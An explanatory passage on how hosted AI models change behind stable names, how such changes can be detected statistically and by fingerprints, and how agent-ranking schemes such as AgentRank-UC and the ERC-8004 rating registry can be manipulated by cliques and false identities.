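OpenAI sold the March and June versions under separate dated names, so the change was not strictly silent. A dated name identifies one release, but an undated name usually points to the newest one, so a developer who uses it can receive a different model without editing any code. A dated name prevents this only until the provider retires that version. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

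A hosted model's behaviour can vary under the same name, even a dated one, for several reasons. The provider can store the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at different levels of precision. Keeping fewer digits makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. The provider may also place system instructions before the customer's text. The serving software turns the model's probabilities into words using settings such as temperature, which controls how often it picks a less likely word. Finally, the provider routes each request to one of many machines, which may not all be set up alike.

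Anthropic says it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, according to Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. It could still change everything else on the list without breaking that promise. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a hosted model as a "service object", whose definition includes the provider, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement as well as the model version.

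### Faults behind the Claude name

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that in the first, Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts on August 5. This affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its machines made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

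A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in software that translates programs for Google's chips, and it could exclude the most probable next word. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users noticed in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the decline look random.

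If customers accept 94% of normal answers and 80% of those from the wrong servers, the overall rate is 93.9% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted and 91.8% when 16% are. A customer whose request reached a wrong server tended to have later requests sent there too. That customer would have accepted about 80% of answers for a whole session while others still accepted 94%, so neither average describes what any one customer experienced. Misrouting also varied by seller, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

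In March and April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse while the models inside it stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the decline to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It told users about this, and reversed the change on April 7 after they complained.
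- On March 26, it released an update that should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

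Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that an executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected. Ratings from Claude Code users in those weeks would therefore have been accurate for Claude Code but misleading about Claude Opus 4.6. Including the harness in a rated entity's name, as Arena sometimes does, would distinguish ratings of the two but would not show that the harness itself had changed.

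### The same weights from different companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host them, and the hosted versions can behave differently. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights, even after allowing for two common levels of precision. By the paper's measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, though the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

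Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses its *K2 Vendor Verifier* to check the companies that host them. The verifier sends each company the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the hosted model calls tools in response to the same requests, and whether each call follows the required format, since software can't carry out a malformed one. The table shows some results for one version, Kimi K2 0905, in November 2025.

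| Provider | Tool requests | In the correct format | Agreement with Moonshot on when to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

When Moonshot reran the test on its own service, the results matched only about 84% of the time, so the company accepts any score above 80%. Together's version met that standard for when to use tools but often wrote the requests incorrectly, while Groq's wrote them correctly but fell short of the standard. At Together's rate, an agent that needed ten correct requests in a row would succeed about 4% of the time, although a harness can have the model retry.

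The low format scores don't show that Together had tampered with the model. Moonshot also tested the weights on vLLM and SGLang, two freely available serving programs, which scored 76.0% and 73.1%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces poor tool use on its software to the chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Moonshot recommends that providers force tool requests into the correct format, so a perfect score may reflect the surrounding software as much as the model.

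Moonshot has an interest in these comparisons because it competes with the companies it tests. It has published its testing program and half of the test requests, which lets others repeat part of the work. In 2026, it released a broader set of six checks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong values for settings such as temperature. Moonshot now enforces the right settings on its own service, but it also found widespread differences between that service and other companies', which users could easily mistake for faults in the model. A full run of the new checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so few customers could run it every day.

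Providers also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of their answers. Li and colleagues, who work for a company that routes requests among providers, found that speed, error handling and maximum text length varied widely in late 2025. The length limit can rule out a job, however good the model is.

Differences are also common among unofficial resellers. *KBF* (2026) audited 42 services on eleven reseller platforms and found 12 inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. This would be expected if some resellers deliberately substituted cheaper models.

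### Testing for a change

A hosted model's answers vary between runs partly because the temperature setting adds randomness by design. Even without that randomness, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words shift slightly depending on which machine handles a request and what else that machine is processing.

Gao and colleagues' test allows for this variation. It can compare two companies, or one company at two dates:

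1. Send the same prompts at both dates and collect several answers to each.
2. Measure how much more the answers differ between the dates than within each date. Gao and colleagues compare texts position by position and count the matches.
3. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups, measure the difference again, and repeat this many times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the two sets of answers came from different distributions.

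With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected changes such as reduced precision with a median success rate of 77.4% in simulations. Each audit of a real service cost less than a dollar. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns against treating a pass as a certificate that a provider is serving the model faithfully. *API-TAIL* (2026) also notes that different serving software can change the output even when the weights and settings are identical, so the auditor has to decide in advance which differences count as a failure.

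Finding out whether a model got worse requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and many more of them. If the true success rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of trials needed at each date is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 trials at each date.

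| Success rate falls from 80% to | Trials needed at each date |
|---|---|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

Agent B did 40 jobs in the two weeks after its operator changed the model. At that rate it would need just over a year to do 1,090, and the operator might well have changed the model again by then. B's success rate could also fall because customers started sending harder invoices.

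Using the same questions at both dates removes that problem and can reduce the number of trials. Suppose 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, which is again a net fall of five points. About 470 questions would then be enough. The saving depends on most results staying the same, so it shrinks if answers vary a lot between runs. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Someone who tested an unchanged model every day at the 5% level would get about 18 a year.

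### Cheap fingerprints

A fingerprint is a small set of outputs that changes when the model does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) get one by sending the letter "x" and asking for a one-token reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the researchers track the average logarithm of each probability. Most changes to a model affect all its weights, so even an unrelated prompt can reveal a change. In tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

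The team watched 189 services from ten providers over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. The team found no changes in 19 OpenAI services. It set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but no provider confirmed any of the changes. The team contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the two that replied, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

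Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, estimate the probabilities instead, by repeating a request many times and counting how often each answer appears. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. After a tiny change in its weights, the model begins with only one of them.

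Daily checks with this second method over 23 days found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, Together AI had redirected the name "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to a different model twice the size. The company recorded this in its public changelog, but a program that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model, even though the name contained a version number.

These methods are inexpensive because they don't need correct answers, but that also means they can't show whether quality fell. No reply to "x" is right or wrong. A model that used to begin its answer with "Sure" or "Yes" and now always begins with "Sure" may read invoices better, worse or as well as before. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the service converted the model's output into text, because the probabilities stayed the same.

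A larger change in output does not reliably mean a larger change in quality either. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues' measure of distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services. Some pairs of services gave very different answers but had almost the same accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong in different ways.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore suggest using fingerprints as an alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. A rating service could check every model hourly and save its 1,090 marked trials for those that had changed. The alarm would still miss some faults. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 24 randomly routed checks would have had only about an 18% chance of including a misrouted request. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them constant. Checks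 on Anthropic's API could not have detected the 2026 decline in Claude Code, because the API was unaffected.

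## AgentRank-UC: PageRank adapted to calls between AI agents

One customer rarely has enough results to tell whether an agent has got worse. All of its customers together might, but each customer's results are private. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a way to pool these results and a formula, AgentRank-UC, that turns them into a ranking. The U stands for usage, or how often other agents call an agent, and the C for competence, or how well it does the work.

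Calls between agents are private, unlike the web links that PageRank uses. When one agent calls another to translate a contract, only those two have a record of the call. A ranking service therefore depends on agents to report their calls, and it has to guard against false reports.

### What callers would report

Krishanamachari and Rajesh call their reporting protocol DOVIS, after its five layers: discovery, orchestration, verification, incentives and semantics. It divides time into epochs of an hour or a day. At the end of each epoch, a caller sends one record per task type for each agent it used. The record contains the number of calls and successes, and totals for quality, response time, cost and risk. It reveals who called whom, but not the prompts or answers. The caller signs the record with a permanent digital key, and a marketplace operator combines the records into a ranking.

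Reporting takes effort and mostly benefits others, so the operator would reward it. Of two equally competent agents, the one that reports more reliably would rank slightly higher.

The caller decides whether a call was a success. The agent that did the work can choose to confirm how many calls it received. In each epoch, the operator would audit a random 1–5% of the combinations of caller, agent and task. It could compare the two sides' counts, check the identifiers of individual calls, or ask for proof from secure hardware. The operator would exclude callers that misreport or reduce their influence. New identities would start with little influence and gain more over several epochs.

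These checks are better at catching invented calls than invented successes. Suppose five colluding agents call one another every hour and report every call as a success. That produces 20 caller-agent pairs, so even a 1% audit would almost certainly reach at least one pair within a day. But the calls happened and both sides' counts match, so an auditor who compares counts would find nothing wrong. To check the successes, the auditor would have to see the work, which the protocol keeps private, or rely on the secure hardware.

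The records also have no field for the agent's version. The version number they include identifies the report format. If an operator replaces the model inside an agent, the new model inherits the old one's record, which loses influence only through decay.

### From reports to a ranking

AgentRank-UC calculates its scores in six steps:

1. **Count calls with decay.** A call that is *a* days old counts as 2^(−*a*/*H*) of a call, where *H* is the half-life. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recommend a half-life of one to seven days. This gives a decayed number of calls, *N*, and of successes, *S*, for each caller, agent and task.
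2. **Smooth the success rate.** With the same prior as for the two invoice agents, the rate is (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2).
3. **Build two graphs.** In the usage graph, the link from a caller to an agent has weight *N*. In the competence graph, its weight is *N* × ln(1 + e^*u*), where *u* rises with the success rate and quality and falls with response time, cost and risk.
4. **Normalise the weights.** Each caller's weights are divided by their total, so that they add up to one in each graph. For a caller that has made no calls, the prior takes their place.
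5. **Solve a PageRank equation for each graph.** The equations are below.
6. **Combine the two scores** in a weighted geometric mean.

If *P* and *Q* are the normalised weights in the usage and competence graphs, agent *j* has a usage score *x* and a competence score *y*:

*xⱼ* = *α* × Σ *xᵢPᵢⱼ* + (1 − *α*) × *vⱼ*

*yⱼ* = *β* × Σ *yᵢQᵢⱼ* + (1 − *β*) × *wⱼ*

The sums run over all callers *i*. The damping factors *α* and *β* do the same job as PageRank's *d*, and the priors *v* and *w* determine where the random jumps go. They can be equal for all agents or favour those with a verified identity or a good test result. The final score is proportional to

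*xⱼ*^*p* × *yⱼ*^(1 − *p*),

where *p* sets the importance of usage, from 0 (competence only) to 1 (usage only). A geometric mean penalises imbalance. An agent with scores of 0.09 and 0.01 has an ordinary average of 0.05 but a geometric mean of 0.03.

### A popular agent and a better one

Suppose a planning agent calls two translation agents, M, which is popular but mediocre, and E, which is excellent but little used. After decay, the planner's counts are 48 calls to M, 29 of them successful, and 8 calls to E, all successful. M's smoothed success rate is 30/50, or 60%, and E's is 9/10, or 90%.

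This example assumes that only success affects competence, to keep the arithmetic short. The competence weight simplifies to *N* × ln(1/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the smoothed success rate, so each call adds 0.92 for M and 2.30 for E. The translators make no calls, the priors are equal, both damping factors are 0.85, and *p* is 0.5.

| | M | E | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 48 | 8 | 0 |
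| Smoothed success rate | 60% | 90% | – |
| Competence weight | 44.0 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Usage score | 0.449 | 0.291 | 0.260 |
| Competence score | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.260 |
| Final score | 0.432 | 0.308 | 0.260 |

M wins, and it would still win with *p* at 0, which ignores the usage graph altogether. A call to E counts 2.5 times as much as a call to M, but M has received six times as many. Krishanamachari and Rajesh write that their formula prevents volume alone from dominating, yet the competence weight is proportional to the number of calls. At these success rates, E needs about 40% as many calls as M to lead on competence. (The planner scores 0.260 although nobody has called it, because the priors and the translators' empty records give it a share.)

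Now suppose the planner gives E 20 more jobs and 18 succeed. If we ignore further decay, E's smoothed success rate is still 90%, but its competence score rises to 0.391, ahead of M's 0.349. M still leads in usage, 0.399 to 0.341. The ranking now depends on *p*, with E first if *p* is below about 0.42 and M first if it is higher.

E could overtake M only because the planner tried E. Krishanamachari and Rajesh expect callers to choose agents partly by their published scores, which creates the same exposure loop as in a recommendation feed. Their selection rule therefore includes a small amount of random exploration.

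Despite decay, old calls lose influence only when the same caller makes new ones, or when that caller stops reporting and the prior replaces its record. If the planner stops hiring translators but keeps filing reports, its 48 calls and 8 calls shrink by the same proportion. Normalising cancels the change, so M keeps 86% of the planner's usage weight.

### What the simulations found

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the formula on simulated agents, since no large market with standard reports existed. The main test had 100 agents, three task types and 40 epochs of 200 calls each. Some agents were popular but mediocre, some were specialists that succeeded about 90% of the time on one task, and others were cheap but risky. After five epochs, the simulation began publishing rankings, which influenced whom the agents called.

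A plain average of each agent's successes did best at picking the ten most competent agents. AgentRank-UC came close, doing much better than usage alone but slightly worse than competence alone.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh reply that the test suited the plain average because each agent was equally good for every caller and results were plentiful. They argue that real reports would be sparse, late and sometimes dishonest, and that an agent's performance might depend on who called it. The objection is reasonable, since a plain average gives reports from fake customers as much weight as reports from real ones. However, the test spread 8,000 calls over 300 combinations of agent and task, or about 27 each, so the plain average did not need much data.

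A more realistic version of the test added noise, lost some records at random, made results vary by caller and included a clique. It compared AgentRank-UC only with its two components, usage and competence. AgentRank-UC's results fell between theirs at every setting of *p* except the two extremes, where it is identical to one of them. The main advantage Krishanamachari and Rajesh had hoped to demonstrate was that combining usage with competence would beat either one alone, but in this test it did not beat the better of the two.

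In another test, at epoch 18, a popular agent's success rate fell by 20 percentage points and a specialist's rose by 7 on its best task. With a half-life of 4 epochs, the ranking soon demoted the popular agent and promoted the specialist. Half-lives of 8 and 16 gave smoother but slower responses. A capable newcomer that arrived at the same epoch rose gradually when all agents had equal priors, and faster when newcomers had a small boost.

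The last test included a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that preferred to call one another. The table shows the results after 36 epochs, averaged over the three tasks.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of the total score | Average competence of the top ten outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
| Plain success average | 6.7% | 0.88 |
| Competence only | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11.7% | 0.83 |
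| Usage only | 15.7% | 0.80 |

AgentRank-UC gave the clique about a quarter less than usage alone did, but more than either of the other methods. AgentRank-UC includes the usage graph, which was the part the clique could exploit.

This attack was also mild. The simulation used each agent's true ability to determine whether its calls succeeded, so the colluders inflated their call counts but did not lie about the results. Lying would hurt a plain average most, and the case for AgentRank-UC rests largely on its doing better in that situation. Krishanamachari and Rajesh also don't report the damping factors or the value of *p* behind these figures, so the figures are hard to reproduce.

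### How much a clique could gain

Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that the scores always exist and are unique, that a newcomer's score is never zero, and that better results never lower an agent's score.

The last guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because better results don't always raise the score either. Suppose a caller uses only one agent, and all 10 calls fail. The smoothed success rate is 1/12, which gives a competence weight of 0.87. Normalising divides this by the caller's total, which is also 0.87, so the agent receives the caller's full weight. It would receive the same if all 10 calls had succeeded. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in EigenTrust, but EigenTrust changes a negative balance to zero, while AgentRank-UC always gives a failing agent a positive weight.

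A further theorem limits what a clique can gain from calling its own members. If the clique's members together have a share *v* of the prior, their share of the usage score can't exceed

*α* + (1 − *α*) × *v*.

If damping is 0.85 and the clique holds 5% of the prior, the limit is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 86%. The clique would reach it only if every agent sent all its calls to the clique, so the limit is of little use for judging a realistic attack.

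Suppose outsiders send the clique 10% of their calls. If the members also make 10% of their calls to one another and the rest to outsiders, the clique's usage share is about 9%. If they call only one another, it rises to 39%, even though outsiders call them no more often, because the clique passes none of its score back.

The competence score is supposed to prevent this. Krishanamachari and Rajesh derive a second limit, on the combined score, which depends on the clique's share of competence. Suppose there are 100 agents with equal priors, the clique has 5 members and 5% of the competence score, and *p* is 0.5. The second limit is then about 85%, hardly lower than the first. With 10,000 agents and the same shares, it is 98%. The clique's actual share of the combined score may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

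The second limit also assumes that collusion leaves the competence graph unchanged, which is unlikely for two reasons. First, callers report their own successes, so members can report that every call to a partner went perfectly. Second, members may not need to lie, because if they call only one another, normalising gives their partners all of their competence weight, however badly the calls went. If outsiders also give the clique 10% of their competence weight, its competence share is 39% too.

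The audits and the limits on new identities might catch such a clique, and the operator could look for groups whose mutual calls suddenly increase. These defences are not part of the formula, and the simulations did not measure how well they work. Observed false ratings, such as those on the public registry ERC-8004, are better evidence of what real attackers do.

### Why symmetric rankings reward false identities

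Some of this weakness is unavoidable. A ranking is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the agents doesn't change anyone's score. PageRank is symmetric, and so is AgentRank-UC's formula when all agents have the same prior. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric ranking is completely safe from Sybil attacks unless it gives everyone the same score.

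*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof. An attacker who ranks below the leader creates a false copy of every other agent and reproduces all the links between them. The attacker's own identity belongs to both networks. The two networks have the same pattern of links, so the leader and its copy must have the same score. If they both still outrank the attacker, the attacker now controls an identity tied with the leader. Otherwise, the attacker has caught up with the leader with its original identity.

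Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one identity rather than a copy of the whole network. Tang's example has the same links as the three-page web used earlier to explain PageRank. If B drops its link to C and exchanges links with one false page, B's score rises from 0.21 to 0.41.

Under the theorem's strict standard, a ranking fails if anyone can gain even one place. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, instead try to limit the damage from manipulation by scoring a page on the chance that the random surfer reaches it before the first jump. A page's own links can't affect this chance, so exchanging links with a false page no longer helps by itself. False identities help only if some of the surfer's walks start from them, which a designer can prevent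 by using trusted seeds, as TrustRank does.

AgentRank-UC could partly achieve this by giving verified agents a larger prior, as Krishnamachari and Rajesh suggest. The formula would then no longer be symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem would not apply, although that alone wouldn't make it safe. AgentRank-UC's guarantees also require every agent to have a prior above zero. This makes newcomers visible, but it means each false identity would still receive some score.

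Another approach gives each asker a separate ranking. PathRank, for example, ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the asker to them. An attacker's false identities are further along the chain than the attacker, so they can't improve its position. Loiseau lists PathRank as safe by Cheng and Friedman's standard. However, PathRank ignores most of the available evidence, and Tang describes a general trade-off between resisting manipulation and using more information.

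That standard can also miss some attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) adds up the scores of all an attacker's identities. It shows that a method can keep every false identity's score below the attacker's own and still let the combined score grow without limit. For a marketplace, the total may matter more than the top score, because each identity can take jobs.

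### Two simpler designs

*Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) describes a similar system. It is a May 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on November 2. Such drafts are works in progress and have no standing as standards.

AQG uses one graph for each type of task. Each job adds 1 to the link between two agents if it succeeded and 0.5 if it was partly done, and subtracts 0.2 for a timeout and 0.5 for a failure. The half-life is 90 days. A version of PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85 turns the links into scores. An agent needs 10 records before AQG publishes its score.

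Volume can outweigh quality here too. An agent that succeeds on 60 of 100 jobs and fails the rest earns a link of weight 40, while one that succeeds on all 10 of its jobs earns 10. AQG then rescales the scores so that the best agent has 1.0 and the worst has 0, so an agent's score can change when a competitor joins or leaves, as in Agent Arena.

The draft reduces the weight of links within a group whose members delegate only to one another and report only good outcomes. A clique could avoid this by hiring one outsider and reporting an occasional failure. Hori states that new agents have no score until an established agent hires them, but the formula gives every agent 0.15 divided by the number of agents. PageRank gives every page the same kind of small share, which link spammers exploited.

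Fetch.ai already uses a system of this kind, called AgentRank, in its agent marketplace, Agentverse. According to the company's *Introducing AgentRank* (2025), the system applies a PageRank-like method to messages between agents. An agent's score rises if many high-scoring agents send it messages. The marketplace's search results depend on this score and other factors, such as how well an agent matches the query.

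Fetch.ai can collect messages more easily than reports of success, because it doesn't have to ask callers how the work went. However, a message doesn't show whether the work was good, and an agent that needs three attempts to answer a question may receive more messages than one that needs a single attempt. Fetch.ai removes messages between agents that belong to the same user, which makes the simplest Sybil attack harder. But it doesn't know who owns agents that run outside Agentverse, so someone could try to raise a listed agent's score by sending it messages from outside agents they own.

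Fetch.ai counts only the last 30 days of messages and updates the scores daily, so a job from 31 days ago has no direct effect on an agent's ranking. The same job would count 79% as much as a new one in AQG, and about 5% as much in AgentRank-UC with a seven-day half-life. None of the three designs ties its evidence to a version of the agent, so if an operator replaced the model yesterday, nearly all the evidence would still come from the old one.

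## ERC-8004: a public registry of ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where anyone can list an AI agent and almost anyone can rate one. Unlike AgentRank-UC, where callers report to a marketplace operator who decides which reports to count, ERC-8004 has no such operator. Because every entry is public, researchers can study who submits the ratings, which they can't do with most other reputation systems.

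A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. It can also run programs called smart contracts, which accept an entry only if it meets certain conditions. People write to the ledger from accounts called addresses, each with a secret key, and pay a small fee for every entry. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like.

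De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries:

- **Identity** gives each agent a number that leads to a file with its name, its abilities and the web addresses where other programs can reach it.
- **Reputation** records ratings from the agent's clients.
- **Validation** records independent checks. For example, a validator might repeat a job and report whether the agent's answer was right.

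Validation could provide better evidence than ratings, but this part of the standard is still under revision, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts with notes for developers. So for now, anyone who consults the registries has only the ratings as evidence.

### Who can rate, and on what scale

In the first version, clients published ratings in their own files, and the blockchain recorded only that the agent had authorised them to do so. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site moved the scores onto the blockchain. Each score had to be a whole number from 0 to 100, and each rater needed a signed authorisation from the agent's owner or operator, normally given when the agent accepted a job.

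The contracts in use since January 2026 dropped both rules. A rating can now be almost any number, positive or negative, and any address can submit one unless it belongs to the agent's owner or an approved operator.

Authorisation stopped a rival that had never hired an agent from giving it a zero. But it also let operators choose their raters, so an operator could refuse to authorise a customer who seemed likely to complain, and could authorise any number of its own false identities. According to the draft, Sybil attacks were still possible. In the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for discussing such standards, one participant wanted to drop authorisation because it "merely inhibits feedback instead of improving its quality". Under the current rule, unhappy customers can always leave a rating, but so can rivals that have never hired the agent.

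The wider range of numbers lets raters report measurements as well as opinions. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples such as 99.77 for the percentage of time an agent was available, 560 for its response time in milliseconds, and −3.2 for a trading agent's percentage return. A whole number from 0 to 100 can't express any of these exactly. However, the average of these three numbers, 218.9, is meaningless, and a slower response would raise it.

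### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected registrations and ratings up to May 13, 2026 from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, and Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
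| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. The study's abstract calls the services in the second row "live", but the count includes any service that a valid file declares, so the share of working agents may be lower.

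On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a customer could not have found them through the registry. On Ethereum, few agents had any ratings. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of the agents registered there up to June 9 had no clients on record.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues argue that strangers can rely on an agent's average rating only if it meets four conditions. The ratings must be commensurable, meaning they measure the same thing on the same scale. The average must be robust, so that a few dishonest raters can't set it to any value they like. Each rating must be grounded in a real interaction. Manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator could gain. They found that a plain average of ERC-8004 ratings meets none of these conditions.

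Each rating can carry a tag that describes what it measures, but raters choose their own tags and scales, so averaging only ratings with the same tag can still mix different scales. On Ethereum, 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. The standard gives "reachable" as an example of a yes-or-no tag, but one rater entered 65 for it. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Limiting scores to 0–100 wouldn't make the scales consistent, because a 4 could still mean four stars out of five or 4%.

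The wide range also makes the average easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating of *v* changes the mean to (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). An attacker who wants the mean to be *t* therefore submits

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could reduce that mean to zero by submitting a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The contract accepts numbers far larger in magnitude than this.

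Under the earlier draft, the worst possible rating was 0, and a single 0 would have lowered this agent's mean only to 99.8. An attacker would have needed 171 zeros to bring it below 90, but at the current price on Base those would cost about 46 cents. Limiting each rating's effect, as Cairn does, therefore isn't enough by itself. Most agents' averages are also much easier to change. Rated agents on Base average about four ratings each, and Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90.

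Raters can attach a file that cites a payment or a task, but the contract doesn't require the file or check it. For example, Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 80 from January, explained only by a comment that standardising agent interactions will change the industry.

Some raters might have hired an agent without attaching any evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, and they submitted 5.1% of the ratings. The other raters could have paid in another way or used a free service, and a program that tests whether agents respond doesn't need to buy anything. The missing payments therefore don't prove that the ratings are false, but someone reading the registry can't tell which ones are genuine.

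Manipulating ratings costs very little. Xiong and colleagues compare the $0.0027 cost of a rating on Base with the median of $0.70 that agents there had received in payments, 259 times as much. The median covers only agents whose payments they could trace, and an agent's past income is not what an attacker would gain. Still, at the typical x402 price of one cent, one extra sale would pay for three false ratings.

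### How reliable is the Sybil flag?

The study flags raters as Sybils if they share a source of funds. A new address can't pay fees until someone sends it money, so the researchers looked up who had first funded each rater and traced the chain backwards. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. The method also links raters on different networks if the same address funded them.

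This method could flag many honest people. Someone who buys cryptocurrency on an exchange often withdraws it to a new address, and an exchange may send cryptocurrency to thousands of customers from the same few addresses. If 100 strangers withdrew money from five exchange addresses and then rated an agent, almost all of them would share a funder with someone else, so the method could flag the whole group. A company that creates and funds addresses for its users would cause the same error.

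Xiong and colleagues leave out funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges often pay customers from ordinary addresses. The study does not mention excluding exchanges, and it does not estimate how many honest raters the method flags.

Its data on payments provide a partial check. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and 713 of these came from flagged raters. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment doesn't make a rating more credible, since raters can enter anything. But they traced 669 of the citations to real payments, so at least 612 of the ratings from flagged raters cite a real payment. Some of these raters may have hired their own agents or copied the details of a stranger's payment from the public ledger, and others may have been genuine customers.

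The raters' behaviour is better evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three-quarters of all ratings on that network. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. The flag does not cover this group because a contract funded it, so the method can also miss Sybils.

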